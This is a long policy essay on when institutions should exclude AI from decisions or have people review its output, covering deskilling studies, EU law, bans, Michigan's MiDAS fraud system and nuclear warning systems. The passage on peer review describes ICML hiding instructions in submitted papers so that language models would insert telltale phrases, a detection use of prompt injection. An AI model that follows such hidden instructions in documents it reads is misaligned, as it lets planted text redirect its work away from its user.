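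The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, finding polyps in 31.9% of patients before they used it, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% is weak evidence that they learned something, because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, after about 100 each in the first. Those three had low detection rates to begin with, so the group's average rose when they did fewer of the procedures. The rate for the other four barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%.

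The inexperienced doctors' patients were also older in the last phase than in the first, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in patients with that disease, so both changes should have raised detection. The published comparison of the two phases adjusts for which doctor did the procedure but not for these patient differences, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

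The time between phases also makes the result harder to interpret. The inexperienced doctors' work in the first and last phases was about 17 months apart, and they might have been expected to improve over that time even without AI. If so, their flat results could mean that AI slowed their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little room to improve. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with Okumura's study, since three years is long enough for doctors to get better for reasons unrelated to AI. Okumura's team also included developers of the software.

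Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was real but temporary. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If this is right, skill loss is a greater risk when a hospital's software fails for a day than when the hospital decides to stop using it. However, no doctor in either study was a beginner, and the Norwegian AI phase averaged less than a year, so neither study shows what a hospital should expect after ten years.

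### Skills that people never acquire

Retraining may restore a skill that an experienced doctor has lost, but a trainee who works with AI from the start may never acquire it. Ke and colleagues (2026) call this risk "never-skilling". Trainees are also harder to monitor, because a hospital has no earlier results to compare theirs with, as it does for an experienced doctor.

Experiments on learning address this risk more directly than the colonoscopy studies do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which they gave some participants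 an AI that supplied correct answers on request, then removed it without warning. The table gives participants' scores without AI.

| Test without AI | People who had used AI | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on the software library | 50% | 67% |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The quiz averages come from a summary by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which would make the gap 15 percentage points instead of 17. The gap was largest in debugging, or finding out why code fails, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. Using AI did not save a significant amount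 of time.

The first fractions experiment exaggerates the harm from using AI. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The researchers therefore removed many more weak participants from the group without AI. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

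People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others. Since their pay did not depend on their answers, part of the decline may reflect lower effort rather than lower ability. This distinction may not matter much to an institution, because a reviewer who stops trying when the software goes down misses the same errors as one who has forgotten how to find them. But the participants had used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so they might have recovered by the next day.

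A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested longer use of AI among nearly 1,000 school students learning mathematics in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university, one group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only its usual materials. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48% and the version with hints by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the version with hints largely avoided this loss, so the harm came mostly from how the AI gave help.

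Other experiments also suggest that people do better on later tests when they ask AI for explanations or hints rather than answers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. In the second fractions experiment, participants who asked mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because participants chose how to use the AI. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without access, so the groups clearly differed in more than their use of AI.

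AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored higher by about a quarter of the typical spread in scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. The paper also summarises an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

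The evidence that AI can interfere with learning comes from randomised experiments, so it is stronger than the evidence that AI erodes established skill. But the experiments were all short, and none trained anyone for a profession. A hospital takes a real risk if it gives trainees an AI that answers before they have tried, though nobody can estimate from experiments with fractions and quizzes how much worse those trainees will be as specialists.

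### How often the AI has to be absent

Suppose a hospital's AI raises accuracy by 5 percentage points while it is running. Doctors who have become used to it are 6 points less accurate without it than they would have been if they had never used it. If the AI is absent in a share q of cases, the average change in accuracy compared with exclusion is

5(1 − q) − 6q = 5 − 11q.

This is zero when q is 5/11, or about 45%. Exclusion is more accurate on average only if the AI is absent in a larger share of cases than that. For a gain of b points and a loss of c points, the threshold is b/(b + c).

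Ordinary breakdowns are far below this limit. If the AI is out of service for 20 cases in 1,000, the hospital gets 49 more decisions right because of the AI and about one more wrong because of lost skill. Even if the doctors' accuracy without AI fell from 80% to zero, excluding the AI would produce more correct decisions only if it were unavailable in about 6% of cases or more. The limit matters much more for a doctor who splits the week between a hospital that has the AI and one that doesn't. In the Polish centres, the AI was off in 47% of the later procedures.

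Errors may also do more harm than usual when the AI is unavailable. A cyberattack that disables the AI could also cut off access to patient records and laboratory results, leaving doctors with little besides their own judgement. If each error at such times does ten times the usual harm, the limit in the example falls from 45% to 5/(5 + 60), or about 8%.

The hospital will overestimate the benefit of AI if it compares results with and without AI among doctors who already depend on it. The gain is 5 points relative to doctors who have never used the AI, but this comparison would show 11 points, because the dependent doctors' lost skill lowers their results without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the results of earlier colonoscopy trials. Zhou considers that hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. In Budzyń and colleagues'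 own data, detection with AI in the later period was 2.9 points higher than without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced. If the AI caused the whole decline, excluding it would have been better no matter how rarely doctors had to work without it.

Average accuracy also leaves out the value of being able to switch the AI off for good. A hospital that discovers a serious fault in its software may need to work without it for months, which isn't safe if its staff have forgotten how. It may not even discover the fault unless somebody can still recognise a wrong answer. These risks are a better reason to preserve skill than occasional breakdowns, but they don't require every doctor to avoid AI. A group of doctors who keep working without it could check the others' results and retrain them if necessary.

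### AI-free practice and training without AI

An institution can use AI for most cases and exclude it from enough others to keep its staff in practice. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff do with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees. Neither letter includes a test of this practice.

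In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) used a simulation to estimate the effect of regular practice without AI. Simulated people who did 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more of their ability than those who worked without it only when it failed. This is not independent evidence that practice helps, because the equations make skill grow with practice and fade when people delegate. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting in medicine using the decline in Poland, where doctors were already doing nearly half of their procedures without AI. If that decline was a real loss of skill, far more practice than 20% failed to prevent it. If it came from a change in patients, the simulation has the wrong speed of forgetting.

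The Polish centres thus ran something like an accidental test of AI-free days, and the result is not encouraging. But the doctors were doing their usual work on those days, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone told them what they had missed. Practice might work better on past cases with known answers, where doctors can learn from each mistake. It would also mean that no patient has to go without any benefit the AI would have brought.

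Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's output might also preserve skill, because they then do the whole task on every case. They could also learn from cases where the AI disagrees and turns out to be right. This is plausible, but the experiments that tested this order measured decision quality at the time, not skill months later.

Advice about trainees conflicts. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving them detection software first, because inexperienced doctors were the ones it helped. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the same software will keep trainees from learning to search for themselves. Both could be right, since the software may protect a trainee's current patients but leave the trainee less able to protect future ones. One compromise would be to introduce AI only after doctors reach a set detection rate without it. The Norwegian trial came fairly close to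 this, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

A hospital could test whether AI-free practice works by randomly assigning some doctors to regular sessions without AI and letting the others use it all the time. Every few months, both groups would read the same set of past cases unaided. The hospital would have to supervise the sessions, since 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings.

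## Review requirements and AI bans in practice

A law or internal policy often determines whether an institution must exclude AI from a decision or have a person review its output. Required review depends on reviewers being able to tell when the output is wrong, while a ban depends on people obeying it even when nobody would notice a colleague asking a chatbot.

### Human review in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing, courts and medicine. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. Suppliers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help overseers remember that they may trust the output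 automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Being aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Most people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew that the AI made errors and still often accepted its wrong labels. Judging the case before seeing the AI's advice is a stronger remedy, and it protected the trainee teachers in Yan's study, but Article 14 does not require it. The Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no test of whether they do. Suppliers have to declare the system's accuracy but not how accurate people are when they use it.

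The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. If each would accept a false match 30% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it 9% of the time. But both review the same match, so the true figure could be much closer to 30%. EU or national law can also waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities, who are likely to be among the main users.

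Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and court work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on technical standards that were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

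The same amendment weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", and now they only have to take measures to support its development. It is unclear how much protection this removes, since physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the processing is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises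 it. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. Article 22 therefore restricts decisions made by AI alone, and leaves organisations free to choose between excluding AI and having a person review its output.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that a decision is solely automated unless a person takes a meaningful and active part in it. Without this requirement, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by employing a clerk to approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

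Even so, Wilson, Swana and colleagues write in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the vast majority of AI systems in use probably fall outside the rule because a person is involved somewhere. People whose cases these systems help decide then lose the safeguards they would have had if no person had been involved.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill on data protection, but the 2016 wording still applies. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft by the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that talks cannot start until the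 European Parliament has agreed its own.

### What the bans still allow

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, but not all of these bans leave the decision to people. For example, the ban on AI systems that score people on their social behaviour and so lead to unjustified treatment is meant to stop such scoring, not to have officials do it by hand. The newest bans, in force since 2 December 2026, don't concern decisions. They cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

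Other rules come closer to exclusion. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which restricts AI in therapy, became law on 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy on AI use for the state's district courts (Bar and Bench, *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*). In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, barred the scientists who assess its grant applications from using generative AI for that work.

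| Rule | What people may not use AI for | What they may still use it for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety purposes |
| AI Act, crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend from profiling or personality alone | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts |
| Illinois, therapy | Making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients | Administrative work, and treatment plans that a licensed professional reviews and approves |
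| Kerala, district courts | Reaching findings, reliefs, orders or judgments | Assistance under human supervision |
| NIH, grant review | Analysing applications and writing critiques | Work outside the assessment |

Three of these bans contain a review rule. Police may use AI once they have other evidence, Illinois therapists may use it to draft a treatment plan, and Kerala's judges may use it to assist them under supervision. These rules allow AI to help with a decision but not to make it, a distinction that is hard to maintain. For example, a judge in Kerala who read an AI summary of the evidence could obey the ban on AI findings and still make a finding that depended on what the summary left out.

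According to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025), the policy requires courts to log every use of AI, including the tool and how someone verified its output. If judges log honestly, the High Court could later compare cases decided with and without AI assistance. The EU rules on oversight don't require that comparison.

Few of these bans are based on a claim that people are more accurate than AI. European lawmakers justified Article 5 by saying that the practices violate fundamental rights and contradict the EU's values. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois law protects patients from unqualified AI products and the jobs of thousands of therapists. The NIH's main concern was confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an application into a commercial chatbot discloses the applicant's unpublished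 ideas. A trial showing that AI writes better critiques would not address that concern, but running a model on the NIH's own secure computers might.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green examined more than forty government policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and argued that requiring review can be worse than useless. The argument runs as follows:

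1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they cannot. People follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and do not reliably correct a tool's errors or biases.
3. A requirement to have a person oversee a flawed tool therefore does not prevent the harm the tool causes.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the tool look safe. Agencies adopt tools that they could not otherwise justify, and when something goes wrong they can blame the person who was supposed to be watching.
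5. Agencies should therefore have to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to examine and approve that case.

In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

The second premise is too strong as a general claim, since the law students who checked debt cases corrected more than half of their assistant's mistakes. But Green is concerned with whether people can make up for a bad tool's faults, and Vicente and Matute's participants could not. These mixed results support Green's conclusion, because if oversight works in one office and fails in another, an agency cannot know without testing whether its own will work.

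The fourth premise is harder to check because it concerns what agencies would have done without the requirement, and nobody has counted the tools they would have abandoned. It is plausible where governments want to cut costs and need an answer to critics. But an agency that could not point to a human overseer might have adopted the same tool without one.

Another objection is that Green's proposal puts the burden of proof entirely on the new tool. The Los Angeles court that handles debt claims has never had to prove that its procedure works, and it rejected none of the six defective requests in Worledge and colleagues' sample. While an agency gathers evidence about a tool, people keep making errors without it. A fairer version would require the agency to test its current procedure on the same cases, so that it also weighs the harm of a long delay in adopting a good tool.

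### Regulating people and machines together

Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers insert people into automated decisions carelessly, but they don't conclude that oversight fails. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that an algorithm lacks common sense and adds a person, hoping to get the strengths of both. But a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone. For instance, an operator may lose track of what the machine is doing, or have only two seconds to take over from it.

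Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first why a person should be involved. The person may be there to correct errors, keep the service running when the machine fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, take responsibility, slow the process down, or only to preserve a job.

This answers part of Green's argument, since most of the evidence behind it concerns error correction. A caseworker who phones a family before stopping its benefits gives the family a hearing and some time, even if the caseworker never overturns the algorithm's decision. But the agency should not then tell the public that the caseworker is there to catch mistakes. A person can also be good at one role and bad at another. For example, someone whose job is to get through cases quickly cannot also slow the process down.

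Crootof and colleagues argue that once lawmakers have chosen the human's role, they should regulate the whole human-machine system, including the technology, the people who use it and the organisation around them. Regulators already do this with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For AI in breast screening, this might mean limiting how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, having the radiologist record a judgement before seeing the AI's marks, and telling radiologists which cancers they missed.

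Critics used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. Article 14 of the final Act still deals mainly with what the system must let the overseer do. A separate article requires organisations to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't limit how much work each overseer is given. A hospital could meet these duties and still give a radiologist too little time to disagree with the AI.

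The two proposals are compatible, because an agency could design the whole system as Crootof and colleagues suggest and then have to show that it works, as Green demands. The difficulty is that this takes time and expertise. A nuclear regulator can spend years on one reactor, but a town council may buy a dozen tools a year and have nobody who can run a trial. In practice, small agencies may have to choose between copying an arrangement that someone else has tested and excluding AI from the decision.

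### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It compared people's claims with employers' records and, where these conflicted, sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If nobody answered in time, the system could make a finding of fraud, and the agency demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, and in 2017 it published the results of a review of nearly 63,000 findings:

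| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

By these figures, the state wrongly accused people of fraud about 44,000 times, and staff had taken part in about 10,000 of those cases.

Human involvement may not explain the halved error rate, because staff may have received different cases, such as those where the claimant had replied, and a reply would itself have made an error easier to spot. Even so, the figures show how little a requirement for "some" human involvement can guarantee. If Michigan had been subject to a rule like Article 22, and regulators had accepted any human participation as enough, more than 22,000 findings would have complied even though nearly half of them were wrong.

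The review did not measure how often staff wrongly accused people before MiDAS, so it does not directly compare the system with exclusion. It also does not cover fraud that the system missed. Still, exclusion would very probably have done less harm. Even careless staff would have had trouble making 63,000 fraud findings by hand in under two years. Their slowness would have limited the damage, as would having to speak to some of the people they accused.

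MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so its failure is weak evidence of how accurate a modern AI would be at the same task. A better model would make fewer false accusations, but oversight would be no better at stopping the remaining ones if the agency still treated people who did not respond as guilty and gave staff no time to investigate.

### Whether people obey bans

Academic peer review provides some of the best evidence on compliance, because conferences collect thousands of reviews and can search them for signs of AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that allowed either limited help from language models or none. To check compliance, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that a human reader would not notice but that would lead a language model to put particular phrases in its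 review.

The organisers reported in March 2026 that about 500 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had submitted reviews containing the phrases. These made up about 1% of all reviews. Most of these reviewers were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, so the conference rejected nearly 500 papers linked to them.

The 1% figure is weak evidence of good compliance, because the trap only worked on reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and submitted its output without rewriting it or noticing the hidden text. The rate among reviewers under the strict policy was also higher than 1%, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. These reviewers also had unusually strong reasons to obey, since their own papers were at stake and a more permissive policy was available.

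Allowing people to use AI doesn't guarantee that they will check its output either. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let its 2026 reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews in full. This suggests that many reviewers let AI do the work instead of checking what it wrote. It doesn't show that ICML's ban worked better than ICLR's permission, because the estimate comes from a different method.

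Employees in ordinary workplaces seem no more likely to follow the rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half of the employees who used AI said they had hidden their use of it and presented its output as their own work, and almost half said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Some of these breaches concerned confidential data rather than a ban on AI. Even in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, some people who were supposed to work without AI used it despite stricter warnings.

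How easily a ban can be enforced depends largely on who controls the tool. A hospital can hide the AI's marks from a radiologist by changing a setting in its own software, and the radiologist has no easy substitute. A judge, however, can get a chatbot's opinion on a file with just a phone. Bans on specialised tools are therefore much easier to enforce than bans on AI help with reading and writing, which make up most of the work of courts, grant reviewers and therapists.

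### How secret use can make a ban worse than review

Suppose that staff in an office decide 84% of cases correctly without AI and 82% with an approved AI whose output they review openly. Exclusion is the better policy if everyone obeys. Now suppose that people who secretly use an unapproved chatbot get only 74% right, because they give it part of the file and can't ask a colleague about its answer. If they do this in a share s of cases, accuracy under the ban is

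84(1 − s) + 74s = 84 − 10s.

| Share of cases with secret AI use | Accuracy under the ban | Accuracy with open review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 82% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 82% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 82% |
| 35% | 80.5% | 82% |

The ban stops being worthwhile when secret use exceeds 20% of cases. More generally, if accuracy is E under real exclusion, R with open review and S with secret use, and secret use is the worst of the three, the limit is

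(E − R)/(E − S).

A ban that would be only slightly better than review if everyone obeyed it therefore loses its advantage when even a small share of people cheat. If review were 10 points worse than exclusion instead of two, the ban would be at least as good as review even if everyone cheated.

The example assumes that secret use is worse than open review, which need not be true. A careful employee with a strong model might do better than the approved system, so each breach of the ban would improve the office's results. The office would not find out, though, because it would credit the improvement in its records to people working without AI.

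Secrecy also makes errors harder to repair. Michigan could re-examine its fraud findings because it knew which ones the computer had made. Suppose a court's judges had been consulting a chatbot against the rules. If the court then learned that the chatbot had been misstating a statute for six months, it would not know which judgments to reopen. An institution considering a ban should first estimate how often people would break it, perhaps through an anonymous survey, and compare that figure with the limit.

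### Responsibility

Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue in a 2026 commentary for keeping certain decisions away from AI even if it were more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. Their argument concerns the choice of treatment, which means deciding which risks a particular patient should run. Patients often differ from the people in the trials behind the guidelines. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", they write, and somebody has to be accountable for that decision.

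They add that this responsibility is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

This is a strong argument against letting AI alone choose treatments, and against a doctor signing whatever the AI proposes. It doesn't support excluding AI, since a doctor can read an AI's analysis, think about it and still take responsibility. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to welcome AI's growing accuracy. Their argument would favour exclusion only where seeing the output reliably stops people from thinking for themselves, and whether it does is an empirical question.

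A more basic objection is that having someone to blame does not help a patient harmed by a worse decision. If AI alone saved more lives, families might reasonably prefer that to a doctor's accountability. A hospital or manufacturer could still pay compensation and face punishment, as companies do when a machine injures someone. Responsibility can even make review unfair, because a doctor who has two minutes to check an AI's work takes the blame for errors that nobody could have caught in that time. Green warns about this kind of blame-shifting.

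Closer scrutiny before elections did not make the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study noticeably better at preventing misconduct. This weakens, but does not rule out, a reply Parsons and Rodman could make, that accountability improves decisions as well as assigning blame because people take more care when they must answer for the result.

### Irreversible harm

Irreversibility matters most in decisions about war, especially the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks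 contained that agreement.

Neither statement excludes AI from the decision. An officer who approves a strike because an AI recommends it is "involved", and a government could call this human control. The statements rule out AI deciding alone, at least on paper, but don't specify how much the person must know or how much time they must have to think. They therefore have the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22, and there is no regulator to interpret them.

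Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of why a person should be involved. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts how, in 1983, a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm to be false, partly because five seemed too few for a real attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

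Petrov's decision was a case of successful review, not exclusion, since he saw the system's output and rejected it. He could do so because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the system did not take into account. But according to the essay, little can be concluded from one case, since nobody hears about the times when warning systems worked well. It is also unknown how many other officers would have believed the alarm.

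Even very good review may not be good enough when one error is a catastrophe. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and officers correctly dismiss 99% of them. The chance that at least one gets through in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Catching 99% of an AI's errors would be an excellent result for reviewers in a screening programme, but that rate would be unacceptable for decisions about using nuclear weapons. A country also can't improve its review of those decisions by learning from failures.

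A counterargument is that irreversible harm makes accuracy more important. People also launch weapons by mistake, and failing to recognise a real attack can be irreversible too. If an AI raised fewer false alarms than people reading the same radar screens, excluding it would increase the danger. The fact that an error is irreversible is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer human error to machine error.

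Rules for using AI in nuclear launch decisions should treat false alarms and false reassurance differently. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for more evidence, but it cannot recall a missile. It could let AI give reasons not to launch while keeping AI recommendations to launch away from the people who decide. The country would then lose time if the AI gave false reassurance, but a false alarm from the AI could not start a war. Hospitals can apply the principle in reverse, as in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which let AI raise a suspicion of cancer but not dismiss one.

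### The same error everywhere

When one system replaces many separate decision-makers, a single fault can affect all the decisions. Suppose 100 courts each have a 1% chance of misreading a new law. If each court reads it independently, about one will get it wrong, and people can appeal to a court that probably got it right. If all 100 rely on the same AI, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of mistaken courts is the same, but if the AI is wrong, an appeal won't help because the appeal court has consulted the same system.

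Military systems carry the same risk. If every warning station ran the same model, a trick of the light that caused an error at one could cause it at all of them, and commanders might take their agreement as confirmation. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately.

A fault shared across an AI system's decisions is at least easier to correct than the separate habits of many officials. People share errors too, because they attend the same schools and follow the same manuals. An institution worried about uniform mistakes could use several AI systems from different suppliers, though systems trained on similar data may still make the same errors.

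How much a later correction helps depends on how quickly someone finds the fault and whether the damage can be undone. Michigan's agency corrected its findings only after people had lost wages, tax refunds and, in some cases, their homes. A court can reopen a judgment, but in a nuclear crisis there would be no time for an audit, so the argument for keeping AI out of some judgments entirely is strongest there. A government could exclude AI from only a few stations, whose staff read the raw signals themselves, so that at least one source of warning could not share a fault in the AI.

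## How the comparison changes as AI improves

Developers have already replaced most of the AI systems in the studies above. As AI improves, wrong advice becomes rarer, but reviewers catch a smaller share of it and have more output than they have time to check. The errors of a very capable AI may also stop being random, which could strengthen the case for exclusion even though rarer errors weaken it.

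### Wrong advice becomes rarer

Showing people an AI's advice raises their average accuracy once the AI's error rate is below break-even, and error rates can fall past that level quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023 the best model got 61% of them wrong, and human experts got 35% wrong. About a year later, a model got 12% wrong. In the earlier example, exclusion was best above an error rate of 25% and AI alone was best below 17%. If its AI had improved this fast, an office would have had to switch from exclusion to review and then to AI alone in about a year.

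An exam score doesn't give a model's error rate on an institution's own cases. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Average error can also fall while severe errors stay as common as before. If people working alone make fewer severe errors, an institution that cares mainly about avoiding them still has a reason to exclude the AI.

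### Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors

People who search for something rare often miss it. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

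Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar pattern among breast radiologists in 2013. They added scans that showed cancer to a clinic's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read the scans in a session where half of the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session.

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and the people reviewing its output miss a larger share of them. Inattention explains only some of the extra misses. When errors are rare, a doubtful case is more likely to be fine, so reviewers can reasonably let more of these cases through. But the institution still catches a smaller share of errors than it did when it first tested its reviewers.

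Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affects effort in a 2022 experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter assessed the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications, and Dell'Acqua knew the applicants' actual ability from an international test of adult skills. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed the AI's recommendations more readily and were less accurate than recruiters with a worse one. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects. A CV contains little evidence of mathematical ability, so the recruiters may have had less reason to keep checking than a radiologist with a scan.

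An invented example shows how much falling attention can matter. Each AI handles 1,000 cases, and a person reviews every one:

| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors left | 40 (4%) | 8 (0.8%) |

The reviewers catch a much smaller share of errors with the better AI, yet the institution makes a fifth as many errors. Even if they caught none, the institution would make fewer errors than before, because the better AI alone makes fewer than the weaker AI and its reviewers made together. When the AI improves only slightly, the reviewers' loss of attention can outweigh the gain. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 8% and the share of errors caught fell from 60% to 45%, the rate of uncaught errors would rise from 4% to 4.4%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were in a similar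 situation.

Review is also harder to justify with a better AI. If each case takes three minutes to review, the 1,000 cases in the example take 50 hours, which is 50 minutes per error caught with the weaker AI and 25 hours per error caught with the better one.

Reviewers also overturn some correct answers. If they overturn only one in 200, they add about five errors with either AI. That is far fewer than the 60 they catch with the weaker AI but more than the two they catch with the better one, so the institution would make fewer errors by letting the better AI decide alone. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors caught were, on average, more than two and a half times as harmful as the errors added.

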